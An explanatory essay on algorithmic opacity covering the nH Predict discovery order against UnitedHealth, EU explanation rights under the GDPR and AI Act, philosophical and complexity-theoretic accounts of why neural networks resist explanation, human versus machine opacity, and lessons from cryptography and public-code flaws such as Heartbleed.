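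After a judge dismissed several of the plaintiffs' legal claims, the main remaining question was whether UnitedHealth had broken its contracts. The company had stated in its plan documents that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would decide on insurance claims. The plaintiffs therefore needed evidence of who or what had decided them, but UnitedHealth resisted many of their requests. Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins of the US District Court for the District of Minnesota settled the dispute over these requests on 9 March 2026 in the *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery*, which covers seven subjects.

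| Subject | What UnitedHealth had to produce | What it could keep back |
|---|---|---|
| Policies | Policies and training material on claims for skilled nursing facilities since January 2017, and documents discussing nH Predict | Documents on compliance with general medical standards, and policies for facilities where it does not use nH Predict |
| Development and use | Documents on how nH Predict works, what its makers wanted from it and whether they meant it to replace doctors' decisions, with the names of those involved | The data, rules, source code and medical guidelines behind the program |
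| Money | Documents on the purchase of naviHealth to handle claims for care after hospital, and on expected savings | General figures on the companies' value, revenue and profits |
| Investigations | Documents on government investigations into its use of nH Predict or other AI for these claims | Internal investigations into other algorithms |
| Staff incentives | Documents on the evaluation, pay and discipline of care coordinators and medical directors since November 2017 | Disciplinary records of all other naviHealth employees |
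| Oversight | Its internal AI Review Board's documents on nH Predict, and the members' names | Nothing the plaintiffs had asked for |
| Notices ending coverage | Names and contact details of staff who decided on notices for 300 patients, and the names of everyone who trained staff to use nH Predict | The names of staff in the remaining cases |

Elkins let UnitedHealth withhold the source code because she was not persuaded that it was relevant to a breach-of-contract claim. A patient might well need the code and the data to find out why the program predicted a 14-day stay, but the rules on pay and discipline would probably be more useful for learning whether doctors were free to disagree with the prediction.

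The order gave UnitedHealth 21 days. According to Hilton's *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29 to hand over AI claim denial*, the companies then obtained another 30 days, citing the volume and complexity of records from nearly a decade. By then the lawsuit was more than two years old. The order did not decide whether the plaintiffs were right. UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), filed in September, still denied the main allegations and noted that no court had certified the case as a class action.

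Two of the best-known figures from the lawsuit have much weaker support than they appear to. The plaintiffs allege that over 90% of denials are reversed on appeal and that only about 0.2% of patients appeal. They make the first claim "upon information and belief", meaning that they believe it but do not yet have proof. For the second, they cite a study of plans sold on the Affordable Care Act marketplaces in 2021, not Medicare Advantage plans. In the June 2026 essay *The Black Box is Usually a Choice*, Cofone attributes the figures to the lawsuit but then writes that the company knew both facts, which the complaint does not establish.

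Better figures exist for the whole Medicare Advantage market, though not for nH Predict. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* reports that patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of denied requests for advance approval of care, and that insurers partly or fully overturned 80.7% of the denials appealed. That is 115 appeals per 1,000 denials, with about 93 denials overturned at least in part. An appeal rate of 0.2% would mean only two appeals per 1,000.

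Neither reversal rate measures how often insurers wrongly deny care. People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the other 885 denials may include a smaller share of mistakes. To find out, someone would have to review a random sample of all denials. Even if the plaintiffs' reversal figure is right, it does not show that nH Predict has a "90% error rate", as they claim.

A 2024 US Senate investigation found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict. This does not prove that the program caused the increase or that the extra denials were wrong, but it is a good reason to investigate. UnitedHealth could have calculated the increase from its own records, but patients could not, because each saw only their own denial letter.

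### When opacity is a choice

Cofone's essay applies part of *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, a 2026 article by Cofone and Katherine Strandburg. A principal-agent problem arises when one party, the agent, acts for another, the principal, but knows more and has its own interests. The insurer decides both what nH Predict should measure and how much patients may learn about it. If the insurer picks a convenient measure that leads to bad decisions, patients suffer most of the harm, and secrecy makes it harder for them to notice the bad decisions. Cofone concludes that the people who choose opacity often benefit from it.

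Cofone accepts that engineers often cannot say why a deep learning system produced a particular output, but they can still describe what data went in, how they tested the system and how often it makes mistakes. So a vendor cannot justify withholding error rates by saying that its system is too complex to explain. If the vendor has not measured them, Cofone would treat that as a warning sign for prospective buyers.

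Companies that could disclose more usually give two reasons for not doing so. One is that people who know the criteria will game them. Cofone argues that this is a real danger only if people can change what the system measures, can do so easily, and do not become better candidates by doing so. If the loan tool rewards years of punctual repayment, an applicant can satisfy it only by repaying punctually for years, which makes them a better candidate. If the tool rewards people for applying from an expensive phone, gaming is a real danger, because an applicant can easily borrow one without becoming more likely to repay the loan.

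Cofone thinks they rarely do, but the essay gives no count, and the answer surely depends on the field. Fraudsters can adapt fairly easily to a published list of warning signs. In the nH Predict case, patients cannot change their age or diagnosis, though a nursing home that earns more from longer stays could describe them as frailer than they are. The gaming argument cannot justify hiding how many people a system refuses or how often it is wrong, since knowing this doesn't help anybody cheat. In the phone case, applicants might reasonably object to a criterion that works only while they don't know about it.

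The other reason is trade secrecy. Cofone thinks secrecy is often legitimate for consumer products in competitive markets, but less so when a government pays for the system or when the system is used to decide about credit, jobs or insurance. He also objects to treating disclosure as all or nothing. A company can publish its refusal rates, give regulators its validation studies, and let independent auditors read the code under a confidentiality agreement.

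A vendor's case for secrecy may be strongest for the systems that are easiest to explain. If a score comes from an equation with five weights, those weights are most of what a competitor would need to copy it. A neural network's vendor could describe which kinds of information matter most without revealing much that is commercially valuable. The risk of copying is a reason to show the equation to a court in private, which nobody did for Loomis, but it is little reason to withhold the equation from the court.

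### Why a formula is not an explanation

The EU's Court of Justice ruled on a secret credit score in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22) on 27 February 2025. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had, in an automated assessment, rated the customer's finances as too weak. The customer asked the agency how it had reached this result. Article 15(1)(h) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, entitles people subject to certain automated decisions to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

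The Court held that the agency had to explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles it had actually applied to the customer's data. Neither a complex mathematical formula nor a detailed description of every step would meet this requirement.

A small invented example shows why. Suppose a lender calculates an applicant's risk as

risk = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z = 0.4 − 0.00003 × income + 0.6 × missed payments + 0.2 × recent house moves,

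and refuses anyone whose risk is above 0.60. An applicant earns €30,000, has missed one payment and has moved house twice. Then z = 0.4 − 0.9 + 0.6 + 0.4 = 0.5, which gives a risk of about 0.62, so the lender refuses. Somebody who is comfortable with exponential functions, and also knows the cut-off, can work out that one house move fewer would have lowered the risk to about 0.57. Most applicants would need the lender to tell them that. They would also want to know which entries it used, in case they had in fact moved only once.

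The Court suggested that it could be enough to tell people to what extent different personal data would have changed the result. A lender can give this kind of explanation even for a neural network whose rule no engineer can state, by changing one entry and running the network again.

The agency had also relied on trade secrets. An Austrian law generally excluded the right of access whenever disclosure would endanger them, but the Court found that EU law does not allow such a blanket exclusion. A company that claims secrecy must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the person may see. This remedies what Chesterman calls proprietary opacity, but the person now depends on an authority that may itself need an expert's help.

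### The right to explanation in the EU

Lawyers argued for years about whether the GDPR, which has applied since May 2018, contains a right to explanation. In 2020, Chesterman described official guidance that favoured general information about the consequences of processing over an explanation of a particular decision. After *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, people have a right to an explanation of how a company used their data to reach a specific result.

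The right covers only decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects, so a company might try to avoid it by having an employee approve each result. Under the guidance that Chesterman cites, token human involvement does not take a decision outside the right. In its *SCHUFA* judgment of December 2023 (C-634/21), the Court of Justice also held that a credit agency's calculation of a score can be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. Otherwise, the agency could say that it had made no decision, and the lender could say that it did not know how the agency had calculated the score. A decision may still fall outside the right if an employee really weighs the score against other evidence. The GDPR also does not cover data processing by authorities prosecuting crimes, so it would not have helped a defendant like Loomis in Europe.

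Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of some of these decisions. The deployer must have based the decision on the output of a high-risk AI system, even if a human made the final choice. The decision must also significantly affect the person in a way that they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. They can then ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision. High-risk uses under the Act include hiring, assessing people's creditworthiness, and pricing life and health insurance. Article 86 does not apply where EU law already provides the same right, and other laws can restrict it.

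The Act as adopted in 2024 made Article 86 applicable from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying the rules that classify systems as high-risk, and the main duties attached to them, until December 2027 at the latest for the uses on that list. The proposal did not name Article 86, but the article covers only high-risk systems, so a bank could argue that nobody can invoke it while the classification rules are delayed.

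In the loan example, the bank would owe an explanation under Article 86 because it is the deployer, although the vendor knows far more about the tool. Unless the bank's contract requires the vendor to share what it knows, the bank may be able to say little more than that it used a score.

### Depending on the people who explain

A counterfactual explanation tells a rejected loan applicant what would have changed the result, such as one fewer house move. Pamuk, in *Beyond Transparency*, doubts that such explanations give people as much power as their supporters hope. The explanation helps the applicant get the loan next time, but it does not show whether counting house moves is reasonable, and the applicant has to take the advice on trust. Whoever selects the counterfactual also gains some power over what the applicant does next.

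Pamuk worries most about governments. In 2025, the US State Department began using an AI tool to search foreign students' social media for signs of support for terrorist groups. Officials could tell a student that she would have kept her visa if she had removed two phrases from her posts. Other students would then avoid those phrases, and nobody would have to defend the policy.

Fuller disclosure creates a new dependence on experts, because ordinary people cannot do much with a model's parameters and need someone to select and explain the important parts. Government officials often do not understand the systems either, and may hire the same companies that built them. Pamuk argues that these experts can mislead the public, and that they end up making political choices, such as what should count as fair.

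Her main example is the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which helps staff in a Pennsylvania county decide which reports of child neglect or abuse to investigate. The county published much of its data and methods and commissioned outside evaluations. The tool's designers reported that it had reduced racial bias, and a commissioned evaluation found no significant bias. Other researchers found racial disparities in its predictions and thought staff had limited these disparities only by distrusting the tool. Another critic argued that it discriminated against the poor. The experts never resolved the disagreement, and county officials did not publicly justify the choices behind the tool to the families it affected most.

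Pamuk wants officials to justify the system as a whole by explaining why they chose its goal, how well it meets that goal and who gains or loses from it. During the Covid-19 pandemic, the British government used an algorithm to predict grades for school-leavers who could not sit their A-level exams. Almost 40% of students received lower grades than they expected, and good students at large state schools lost the most. Officials explained that they had wanted to prevent grade inflation and keep grades close to past averages. People could judge that reasoning without knowing statistics, and many were furious. After protests, the head of the exams regulator and the most senior civil servant in the education department resigned.

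Pamuk concedes that transparency can still make it easier for people to contest decisions, especially compared with total secrecy, but concludes that it must be combined with other checks on the experts. One such check is experts who do not work for the developer. In court, each side can call its own. Allegheny's openness did not settle the argument about bias, but it gave independent researchers the data to debate it, so the public did not have to rely only on the designers' word.

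Her own proposal also depends on experts. If officials say that a tool treats rich and poor families equally well, somebody has to check the figures, usually a statistician with access to the data. A justification of the whole system also would not tell a loan applicant that the bank had mistakenly recorded two house moves. The applicant needs an individual explanation for that, while voters need to hear why a public agency thinks house moves should count at all.

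## Why builders cannot fully explain their own systems

A vendor can disclose everything it has and still be unable to say why its neural network gives some applicants high scores. Facchini and Termine describe a "received view" among explainable AI researchers, which attributes this opacity to the systems being complex and sub-symbolic. A system is sub-symbolic when its parts do not stand for things we have words for. The received view combines several causes, and a remedy for one may do nothing about another.

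The simplest cause is size. An engineer who read one weight per second without sleeping would need about 31,700 years to read a network with a trillion weights. Comparing printouts of the weights would not show whether two networks compute the same function. Swapping two units in a layer, along with their connections, leaves the output unchanged, so ten units can be arranged in 3,628,800 orders that all compute the same function.

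Another cause is that training, not a programmer, chose the function. Boge and Grünke write its small corrections to the weights as:

new weights = old weights − ε × g

Here g is the gradient, which points in the direction that increases the average error on a small batch of examples fastest, and ε is the step size. The same update rule would work for a network learning to recognise dogs, so the colleague who wrote it cannot explain the lending rule that it produced.

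The network's concepts may also involve many units at once. Suppose a small network has to flag applicants whose form disagrees with the credit register about whether they already have a loan. Let x₁ be 1 if the register lists a loan and x₂ be 1 if the applicant declares one. Boge and Grünke discuss a network of this shape, and these weights make it work:

- unit A = max(0, x₁ + x₂)
- unit B = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1)
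- output = A − 2B

If both entries are 0, the output is 0. If only one is 1, then A is 1 and B is 0, so the output is 1. If both are 1, then A is 2 and B is 1, so the output is 0. The network is right every time, but neither unit detects a disagreement. A counts the loans, B responds only when both entries are 1, and the disagreement shows up only when the output combines them. Anyone can work this out on paper for two units, but in a large network one unit can contribute to a great many such combinations.

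### How a network learned and what it learned

Boge distinguishes two kinds of opacity in deep learning, both of which can affect a network's builders. Under how-opacity, they may not know how the network learned, meaning how training on the data altered the function it computes. What-opacity concerns what the network learned, so builders may not know which features of the data make its predictions succeed. He argues that the two are independent because researchers can investigate either without investigating the other.

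Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby, for example, studied how networks learn by tracking how much information each layer carried about the input and about the correct answer during training. They reported two phases, in which the layers first gained information about the answer and then shed redundant information about the input. Other researchers later found that this result depends heavily on the type of unit in the network. For Boge's purposes, it matters more that the inputs were dots on a sphere, which could have stood for almost anything. By contrast, the physicists who removed mass and angle information from their collision data found out what their network relied on without following its training.

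A network can learn quite sophisticated things. In 2014, Baldi and colleagues tested a deep network on simulated particle collisions, giving it only basic measurements such as the particles' momentum. It beat the other methods they tried. When they added quantities that physicists normally calculate from those measurements, such as the mass of a particle that had already decayed, the deep network improved only modestly, while the other methods improved a lot. Baldi and colleagues concluded that the network had discovered the information in those quantities by itself.

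They could recognise the discovery because they already knew the physics. Physicists would not have that knowledge to guide them at unexplored energies. A lender would have the same problem if its network sorted borrowers without any labels and found an unusually risky group that no credit analyst had ever thought of as a group.

### Size and the order of the examples

The computer scientist Anders Søgaard draws a similar distinction and asks which properties of a network make it opaque. A network is inference-opaque if experts who inspect it cannot say why, in general, it gives a certain output for a certain input. It is training-opaque if they cannot say how, in general, its training data produced its weights. A doctor could explain a diagnosis in either way, by pointing to a patch on the X-ray that looks like a tumour or by saying that earlier patients with the same symptoms had cancer.

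A perceptron shows that a model can be easy to read and still have an obscure history. This example uses the earlier loan perceptron with only the job and home inputs, the same threshold of 1 and the same corrections of 0.5. The job weight starts at 1 and the home weight at 0. In the records, Ana, who has a job but does not own a home, repaid her loan, and Ben, who has both, defaulted.

If Ana comes first, the perceptron wrongly predicts that she will default, so the job weight rises to 1.5. It then wrongly predicts that Ben will repay, and the weights fall to 1 and −0.5. If Ben comes first, the perceptron correctly predicts that he will default, and its weights stay the same. It then gets Ana wrong and ends with weights of 1.5 and 0. After one pass through the same records, the first perceptron would refuse a new applicant who has a job but no home, and the second would accept them. Anyone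 can read the two weights, but nobody can say how they came about without knowing the order of the records. More passes would bring these two perceptrons to the same weights, but nothing guarantees this for large networks.

Søgaard tests whether a property causes opacity by adding it to a model that people understand and checking whether they still understand it. He examines five properties.

| Property | What happens in a simple model | Enough for inference-opacity? | Enough for training-opacity? |
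|---|---|---|---|
| Size | Nobody can follow a decision tree with a million nested conditions, though each part may be easy to derive from the data. | Yes | No |
| Continuous values | A rule with cut-offs for height and age is still easy to follow. | No | No |
| Non-linearity | People cope with income tax, whose rate changes at certain thresholds. | No | No |
| Internal variables with no set meaning | A variable that multiplies volume by density is easy to understand. | No | No |
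| Training on a sequence of small batches | The finished model may be simple, but its weights depend on the order of the examples. | No | Yes, unless the order cannot affect the result |

He also offers the bold hypothesis that no small model is inference-opaque. If he is right, only a smaller model or a summary will make a network understandable, and replacing its continuous values with yes-or-no values will not. Shorter summaries tend to be less faithful. Researchers have removed 19 out of every 20 weights from some networks with little loss of performance, but doing this to a network with a trillion weights would still leave 50 billion, which would take almost 1,600 years to read at one per second.

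Size can't be the whole explanation, though. A model that multiplied each of a trillion inputs by the same weight and added up the results would be enormous but easy to describe in one sentence. A large network is opaque because nobody has found a short description that fits it. Beisbart (2026), in *In Which Ways Is Machine Learning Opaque?*, counts the current lack of informative higher-level descriptions as one of several partial causes of opacity. If that is right, engineers may come to understand a network without making it smaller. The scattered concepts also matter more than Søgaard's test suggests. A variable for mass is easy to understand because somebody has labelled it as mass, but nobody labels the units of a trained network.

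Boge and Søgaard disagree about whether this opacity is new. Boge thinks what-opacity sets deep learning apart from earlier scientific models, whose builders start with some idea of the thing they are modelling. Søgaard replies that the opacity of neural networks is not unique, because other learning methods have the same properties. Boge seems right when deep learning is compared with climate simulations, and Søgaard seems right when it is compared with other kinds of machine learning. A vendor could therefore switch to another learning method and end up with a model just as hard to explain.

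### What Rice's theorem rules out

People sometimes cite mathematical results as proof that nobody can understand software. The best known is Rice's theorem, published by Henry Gordon Rice in 1953, which concerns properties of what a program computes, not how it is written. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no general procedure can correctly decide, for every program, whether the program has it.

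Suppose a regulator had a checker that could tell, for any program, whether it would ever approve a loan. For any program P, the regulator could write a new program that first runs P and then approves a loan. The new program would approve a loan only if P eventually finished, so the checker would reveal whether P finishes. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no procedure can do this for every program, so the checker cannot exist.

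People can still know a great deal about what programs do. Anyone can see that a program whose only instruction is "refuse" never approves a loan. A regulator can also use a checker that sometimes returns "don't know", as long as its yes and no answers are always right. The theorem gives no example of absolute opacity, because it does not identify any program for which nobody could ever learn whether it has the property in question.

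Rice's theorem does not directly apply to an ordinary network that scores loan applications. Such a network performs a fixed number of calculations and stops, and a form can be filled in only a finite number of ways. In principle, the bank could find out which forms lead to which scores by trying them all. But a form with ten fields and a hundred possible values for each could be filled in 10²⁰ ways, and a computer that tested a billion per second would need about 3,200 years. The bank's difficulty is the amount of computation, which Rice's theorem does not measure.

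### How hard it is to find a circuit

Computational complexity theory measures how hard it is to explain a network. Researchers often try to do so by looking for a circuit, a small part of the network that produces some behaviour by itself. Even a network of 300 units has about 2 × 10⁹⁰ subsets, too many to try one by one. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) examines whether a cleverer method could always find the right subset in reasonable time.

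For many versions of the question, the answer is no, assuming that P does not equal NP, as most computer scientists believe. One version is to find a circuit of at most u units, for a given number u, that gives the same output as the whole network for a single input. This problem is NP-complete, so under that assumption no method can solve every case in a time that grows only as a fixed power of the network's size. Keeping the network shallow does not help, and neither does accepting a circuit that is only close to the smallest possible size, under any of the five notions of approximation studied.

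Finding a circuit that matches the network on every possible input is harder still. An engineer can check a proposed circuit on one input by running it once, but even checking it on all inputs may be infeasible. Adolfi and colleagues think this difficulty partly explains why some circuits look faithful in tests on one dataset but fail on other data.

They also found that a computer can answer some questions quickly. It can find units that respond strongly to one given set of examples and weakly to another. It can also find a circuit that reproduces the network's output for one input, and identify at least one unit whose removal would stop the circuit from doing so. That circuit may contain many unnecessary units, but the engineer still learns something true about the network and knows one place to intervene.

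*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) uses a toy network to show how much can depend on what counts as a minimal circuit. The network has two yes-or-no inputs, x₁ and x₂, and six units. Unit 1 outputs x₂. Units 2 and 3 both output x₁. Units 4 and 5 output 1 if the inputs differ, and unit 6 always outputs 0. The network outputs 1 if an odd number of units output 1, so its output always equals x₂.

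Unit 1 alone would give the same result, as would units 2 and 4 together, or units 1, 2 and 3 together. Removing any one unit from the group of three breaks the circuit, so a search that removes one unit at a time can stop there without finding that unit 1 is enough. An engineer who found unit 1 would report that the network copies x₂. One who found units 2 and 4 would report that it compares the two inputs and then undoes the comparison. Both circuits match the network on every input, so a regulator who asked for an explanation could receive two different ones, and neither would be false.

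Hadad and colleagues also compared two ways of finding circuits in small image-recognition networks. One tests a circuit on sample images, and the other proves that the circuit's output stays close to the network's for every slight change to those images. Across four datasets, only between 9.5% and 46.5% of the circuits found by sampling stayed close to the network under all such changes, compared with all of the proven circuits. The proven circuits were only slightly larger, but on a dataset of small photographs each took about 50 minutes to find, compared with about a quarter of a second for sampling. The proofs cover only slight changes to chosen images, and the verification methods they rely on remain limited for the most advanced models.

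Adolfi and colleagues' hardness results concern worst cases. They show that any fast method would fail on some networks, but a particular vendor's network may not be one of them. Trained networks might have a structure that makes circuits easy to find, though Adolfi and colleagues think the evidence so far suggests otherwise. They add that their findings "should not paralyze efforts" to interpret networks. An engineer also rarely needs the smallest possible circuit. If a circuit twice that size shows that the loan tool penalises a foreign place of birth, the extra units will not matter to the regulator.

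### Asking why anyone thought the system fit for its purpose

Kroll (2018) argues in *The Fallacy of Inscrutability* that the search for mechanisms distracts people from asking what a system is for and why it was considered good enough. These questions always have answers, because somebody built or bought the system for a purpose and decided it was good enough. A regulator can ask them who set the requirements, which alternatives they considered and why they rejected them, and how they know the system meets its requirements in practice. Kroll concludes that "no system is wholly inscrutable", and that opacity results from the power of a system's controllers over the people it affects.

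He accepts that mathematics limits the analysis of software, but points out that engineers can design around the limits. For instance, a vendor could write a program that always stops after a set number of steps. He also considers it poor engineering if nobody can reproduce what a system did. Even if a vendor had kept everything needed to replay the loan tool's training, it still couldn't explain the weights, because the record of every update would be far longer than the list of weights. But the vendor could remove a suspicious group of loans from the training data, retrain the network and see what changed.

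In Kroll's credit example, a model might learn that well-dressed borrowers tend to repay, because clothing correlates with income. But nice clothes do not make anyone creditworthy, and people could easily dress up to get a loan. A lender that examined its model properly would reject it. If the lender never checked what the model had learned, Kroll would call that malpractice rather than inscrutability. This is a persuasive account of what lenders owe their customers, but it assumes that the lender can find out that the model relies on clothing, which Boge's what-opacity may prevent.

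The argument is harder to apply to general-purpose models, whose developers do not fix all their uses in advance. Suppose the bank has a large language model read applicants' covering letters and judge how reliable they sound. The developer trained the model to produce useful text and never judged it fit for assessing borrowers, so it cannot give reasons for that judgment. The bank made the judgment, perhaps after trying the model on 200 old letters, and a regulator can ask about that trial. The bank can therefore answer Kroll's question, but it knows less about the model than the developer does.

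Unknown abilities are a bigger problem than unplanned uses. The model might be able to guess an applicant's ethnicity from the phrasing of a letter, and the guess might affect its judgement. If neither company has tested for this, no design document will mention it and no employee will remember deciding on it. Somebody would have to discover it by studying the model or its outputs.

Kroll could reply that the bank chose to use a model whose abilities it had not checked. He criticises people who apply learning methods to data without considering what the results should capture, and suggests that they may do so out of laziness. This criticism is fair to the bank but less fair to the developer, because developers make general-purpose models by training them on very broad data without deciding beforehand everything the models should pick up. A regulator can still hold the developer to a standard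 of care, as we do with doctors, who also cannot foresee every outcome. The developer would then have to explain which abilities it tested for, which it left out, and why it released the model anyway. Those answers would show whether the developer's conduct was justified, but not why the bank refused an applicant.

So Kroll's conclusion is true if it means that there is always a question to ask and somebody to put it to. He also makes the stronger claim that people can always understand a technology through its design, its goals and its measured results. But with a general-purpose model, people can learn little about particular behaviours from the design, and the measurements cover only what somebody thought to measure.

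### Human decision-makers are opaque too

An applicant refused by a loan officer may not get the real reason either. *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (Zerilli, Knott and colleagues, 2019) argues on this basis that we apply a double standard to algorithms and people. People often decide on hunches, cannot observe the processes behind them, and invent plausible reasons afterwards. Kroll, a researcher quoted in the paper, thought that a human credit checker would be more likely to lend to a well-groomed young person than to someone unshaven and dishevelled. Kroll would have rejected a model that did this.

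Zerilli and colleagues support some right to an explanation, but they object to demands for the "innards" of a system, because nobody asks a judge or an official for a description of their brain. When people justify a decision, even after months of thought, they usually name the factor that mattered most and defend it in a few sentences. Zerilli and colleagues think explanations of automated decisions should work at the same level. In 2018, a committee of the British House of Lords wanted regulators to be able to require more transparent AI in fields such as law, medicine and finance, even if it was less accurate. Zerilli and colleagues feared that this would keep better tools out of the fields that had most to gain from them. In a later paper, *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, Zerilli argues that it is often enough to explain a system's decisions as we explain a person's, through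 something like beliefs and aims, provided the explanation tracks what the system does. He accepts that some cases need a deeper explanation.

Søgaard goes further and considers people more opaque than networks. He imagines a doctor whose sleep apnoea patients have all happened to have bushy eyebrows, and who now diagnoses the condition in another man with bushy eyebrows. She may not know that the eyebrows influenced her, and she may have forgotten the patients who taught her the association. Engineers can print out every calculation a network makes, and a vendor can keep its training data, but no hospital has a record of everything its doctors have seen. People can be opaque even to themselves, as noted in the post on Crooked Timber. The mathematical difficulty also extends beyond machines. Adolfi and van Rooij (2023), in *Resource demands of an implementationist approach to cognition*,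 proved that explaining a cognitive system from its circuits would remain computationally hard even if researchers overcame many other obstacles, and that approximation would not remove the difficulty.

In *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, Hill grants for the sake of argument that AI is at least as transparent as people, but denies that this settles anything. Hill's concern is what the opaque part might do. Human minds evolved slowly and in similar environments, so their hidden processes are fairly stable, similar from person to person, and safe in the sense that nobody will decide to turn the universe into paper clips. AI systems change quickly, learn from very different data and serve different goals. They might discriminate in ways that no person would think of, and their human-sounding explanations might hide it. Hill would apply the same standard to people if new kinds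 of people appeared as quickly and varied as much as AI systems do.

This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that equal transparency must mean equal treatment, but "safe" overstates the case for human beings, whose hidden motives have done a great deal of harm. It may be better to say that we have long experience of human prejudices and have built appeals, juries and professional rules around them. Hill's claim about uniformity also needs qualification. AI systems may differ greatly from one another, but one network applies the same rule at every branch of a bank, whereas 500 loan officers each have their own prejudices. An applicant can try another officer if the first is unfair, but will get the same unfair score from the network everywhere the bank uses it.

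The reasons people give for their decisions also act as a kind of commitment, which generated explanations may not. If a loan officer says that an applicant's income was too low, colleagues can hold the officer to that reason when the next applicant has the same income, and officers often hold themselves to it. Generating an explanation of a network's score does not usually change how the network scores the next applicant.

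In other respects the network is easier to hold to account than a loan officer. The bank can submit the same application to it 10,000 times, changing only the surname, and compare the scores. This test wouldn't work on a loan officer, who would soon notice the repetition.

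## What computer security has learned about secrets and hard problems

Cryptographers make messages opaque on purpose, and they have had to learn which kinds of opacity last. In 1883 the linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs listed six requirements for military ciphers. One was that a cipher must not depend on its design being secret and must do no harm if it falls into enemy hands. The only secret has to be the key, a short piece of information, such as a number, that the correspondents can easily change. In the modern form of this rule, called Kerckhoffs's principle, a system should stay secure when everything about it except the key is public.

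An army has to teach its cipher to hundreds of people, and the enemy needs to capture or bribe only one of them to learn it. The army can then replace a key within minutes, but replacing the cipher requires new equipment and training for everybody.

Suppose two spies shift every letter of a message along the alphabet by the same number of places. An enemy who has never heard of this method may take a while to read the message, but one who knows it has only 25 shifts to try. Anybody can study the design of the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), which protects much of the internet's traffic, but its shortest key has 128 binary digits, so there are 2¹²⁸ possible keys, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸. A computer that tried a trillion keys per second would need about 10¹⁹ years to try them all.

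The spies' protection depends on secrecy, so one leak ends it. AES instead protects its users with a hard problem. Attackers know exactly what they have to find, but cannot find it with any realistic amount of computing.

Other ciphers rely on the difficulty of splitting a number into its prime factors. A patient person can work out by hand that 3,233 is 53 × 61, but nobody has published a practical way for ordinary computers to recover two well-chosen primes of 300 digits each from their product. Cryptographers state the assumption like this. Let N be the product of two random primes with n digits each. Then for every efficient algorithm A and every fixed number c,

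Pr[A finds the primes from N] < 1/nᶜ, once n is large enough.

An algorithm is efficient if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of n. The claim remains an assumption because it covers every efficient algorithm, including those nobody has written yet, and nobody has proved it for all of them. The assumption also depends on the type of computer. In 1994 Peter Shor found an algorithm that would factor numbers efficiently on a quantum computer, if anyone could build one large enough. Cryptographers have therefore developed "post-quantum" methods, based on other problems, that they expect to resist quantum computers as well.

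Some ciphers need no such assumption. If the spies add a fresh random digit to each digit of their message and send only the last digit of the sum, an enemy who intercepts a 7 learns nothing about the original digit, because any digit could have produced it. To anyone without the random digits, the message is absolutely opaque, like the lost application form. But the spies need as many secret digits as their message has, so most people use ciphers based on hard problems instead.

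A company that hides its scoring formula, as the developer of COMPAS did, relies on the formula staying secret, and a former employee could leak it in one email. Kerckhoffs's principle suggests a better design for a bank worried about people gaming its rules. The bank could publish the rules, along with its policy of checking one payslip in twenty with the employer, and keep secret only the random numbers that decide which payslips it checks. If those numbers leaked, it could draw new ones the same day.

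A trained network does not fit this picture very well. An encrypted message is opaque only to people without the key, but nobody has a key to the rule a network has learned. Nobody has shown that a particular vendor's rule is hard to find, either. Adolfi and colleagues' results on circuits concern worst cases. Cryptographers would not trust a cipher on that basis, because it might be hard to break for a few keys and easy for the rest. They need problems that are hard for almost every randomly chosen key.

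### What experts missed in public code

Experts are free to examine a system whose design is public, but they may still not know what is in it. OpenSSL is free software that many websites use to encrypt their connections. In March 2012 its developers released a version with a new feature that let one computer check that another was still connected by sending it a short message to repeat. The sender also stated how long the message was. If somebody sent "bird" and claimed that it had 64,000 characters, the other computer sent back "bird" followed by the next 63,996 characters in its memory, which could include passwords or the private keys that protected the whole site.

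The mistake, which became known as Heartbleed, was a missing comparison between the claimed length and the real one. The developer who wrote the code and the colleague who reviewed it both overlooked the mistake. The code was public for about two years before a Google engineer and a Finnish security company independently discovered the problem in spring 2014. Once they pointed it out, any competent programmer could understand it in a few minutes.

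A case from 2026 took much longer. The programming language PHP powers up to 70% of websites, according to CBS News' *What to know about the PHP bug*. Its code is public, and OffSeq's *PHP2Shell in the wild* (2026) lists two critical flaws as affecting every version from 5.4.0, released in 2012, to 8.5.11. Under the right conditions, either flaw let a stranger run their own code on someone else's server.

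PHP's developers had known part of the answer for two years, according to the PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026). In 2024, while fixing a problem found by an outside audit, a developer noticed signs that PHP could corrupt its own memory if a request reached its memory limit at the wrong moment. The team suspected that attackers might be able to exploit this, but found no way to do it. Every repair they considered had drawbacks, such as breaking other people's software, and because they decided by consensus, the work kept stopping and starting.

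On 11 August 2026, a researcher at the security firm Calif reported a working attack based on the same problem, and OpenAI independently reported the same cause that day. According to CBS News, the researchers used an advanced OpenAI model. So the developers had full access to the code and knew about the fault, but they lacked the most important information, which was what an attacker could do with it.

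From August, the fault was opaque to the public but not to a small group of companies and developers, who kept it secret while they worked on a repair. On 20 October, two days before the planned release, the flaws' reference numbers began circulating online, and the team published the repair the next day. *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026) reports that PHP fixed seven more critical flaws in November, one of which came from an incomplete repair in October.

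Ross Anderson, a security engineer at Cambridge, argued in *Security in Open versus Closed Systems* (2002) that, in an idealised case, open and closed code are equally secure. He started from the common finding that, in large programs, the time needed to find the next flaw grows in proportion to the testing already done.

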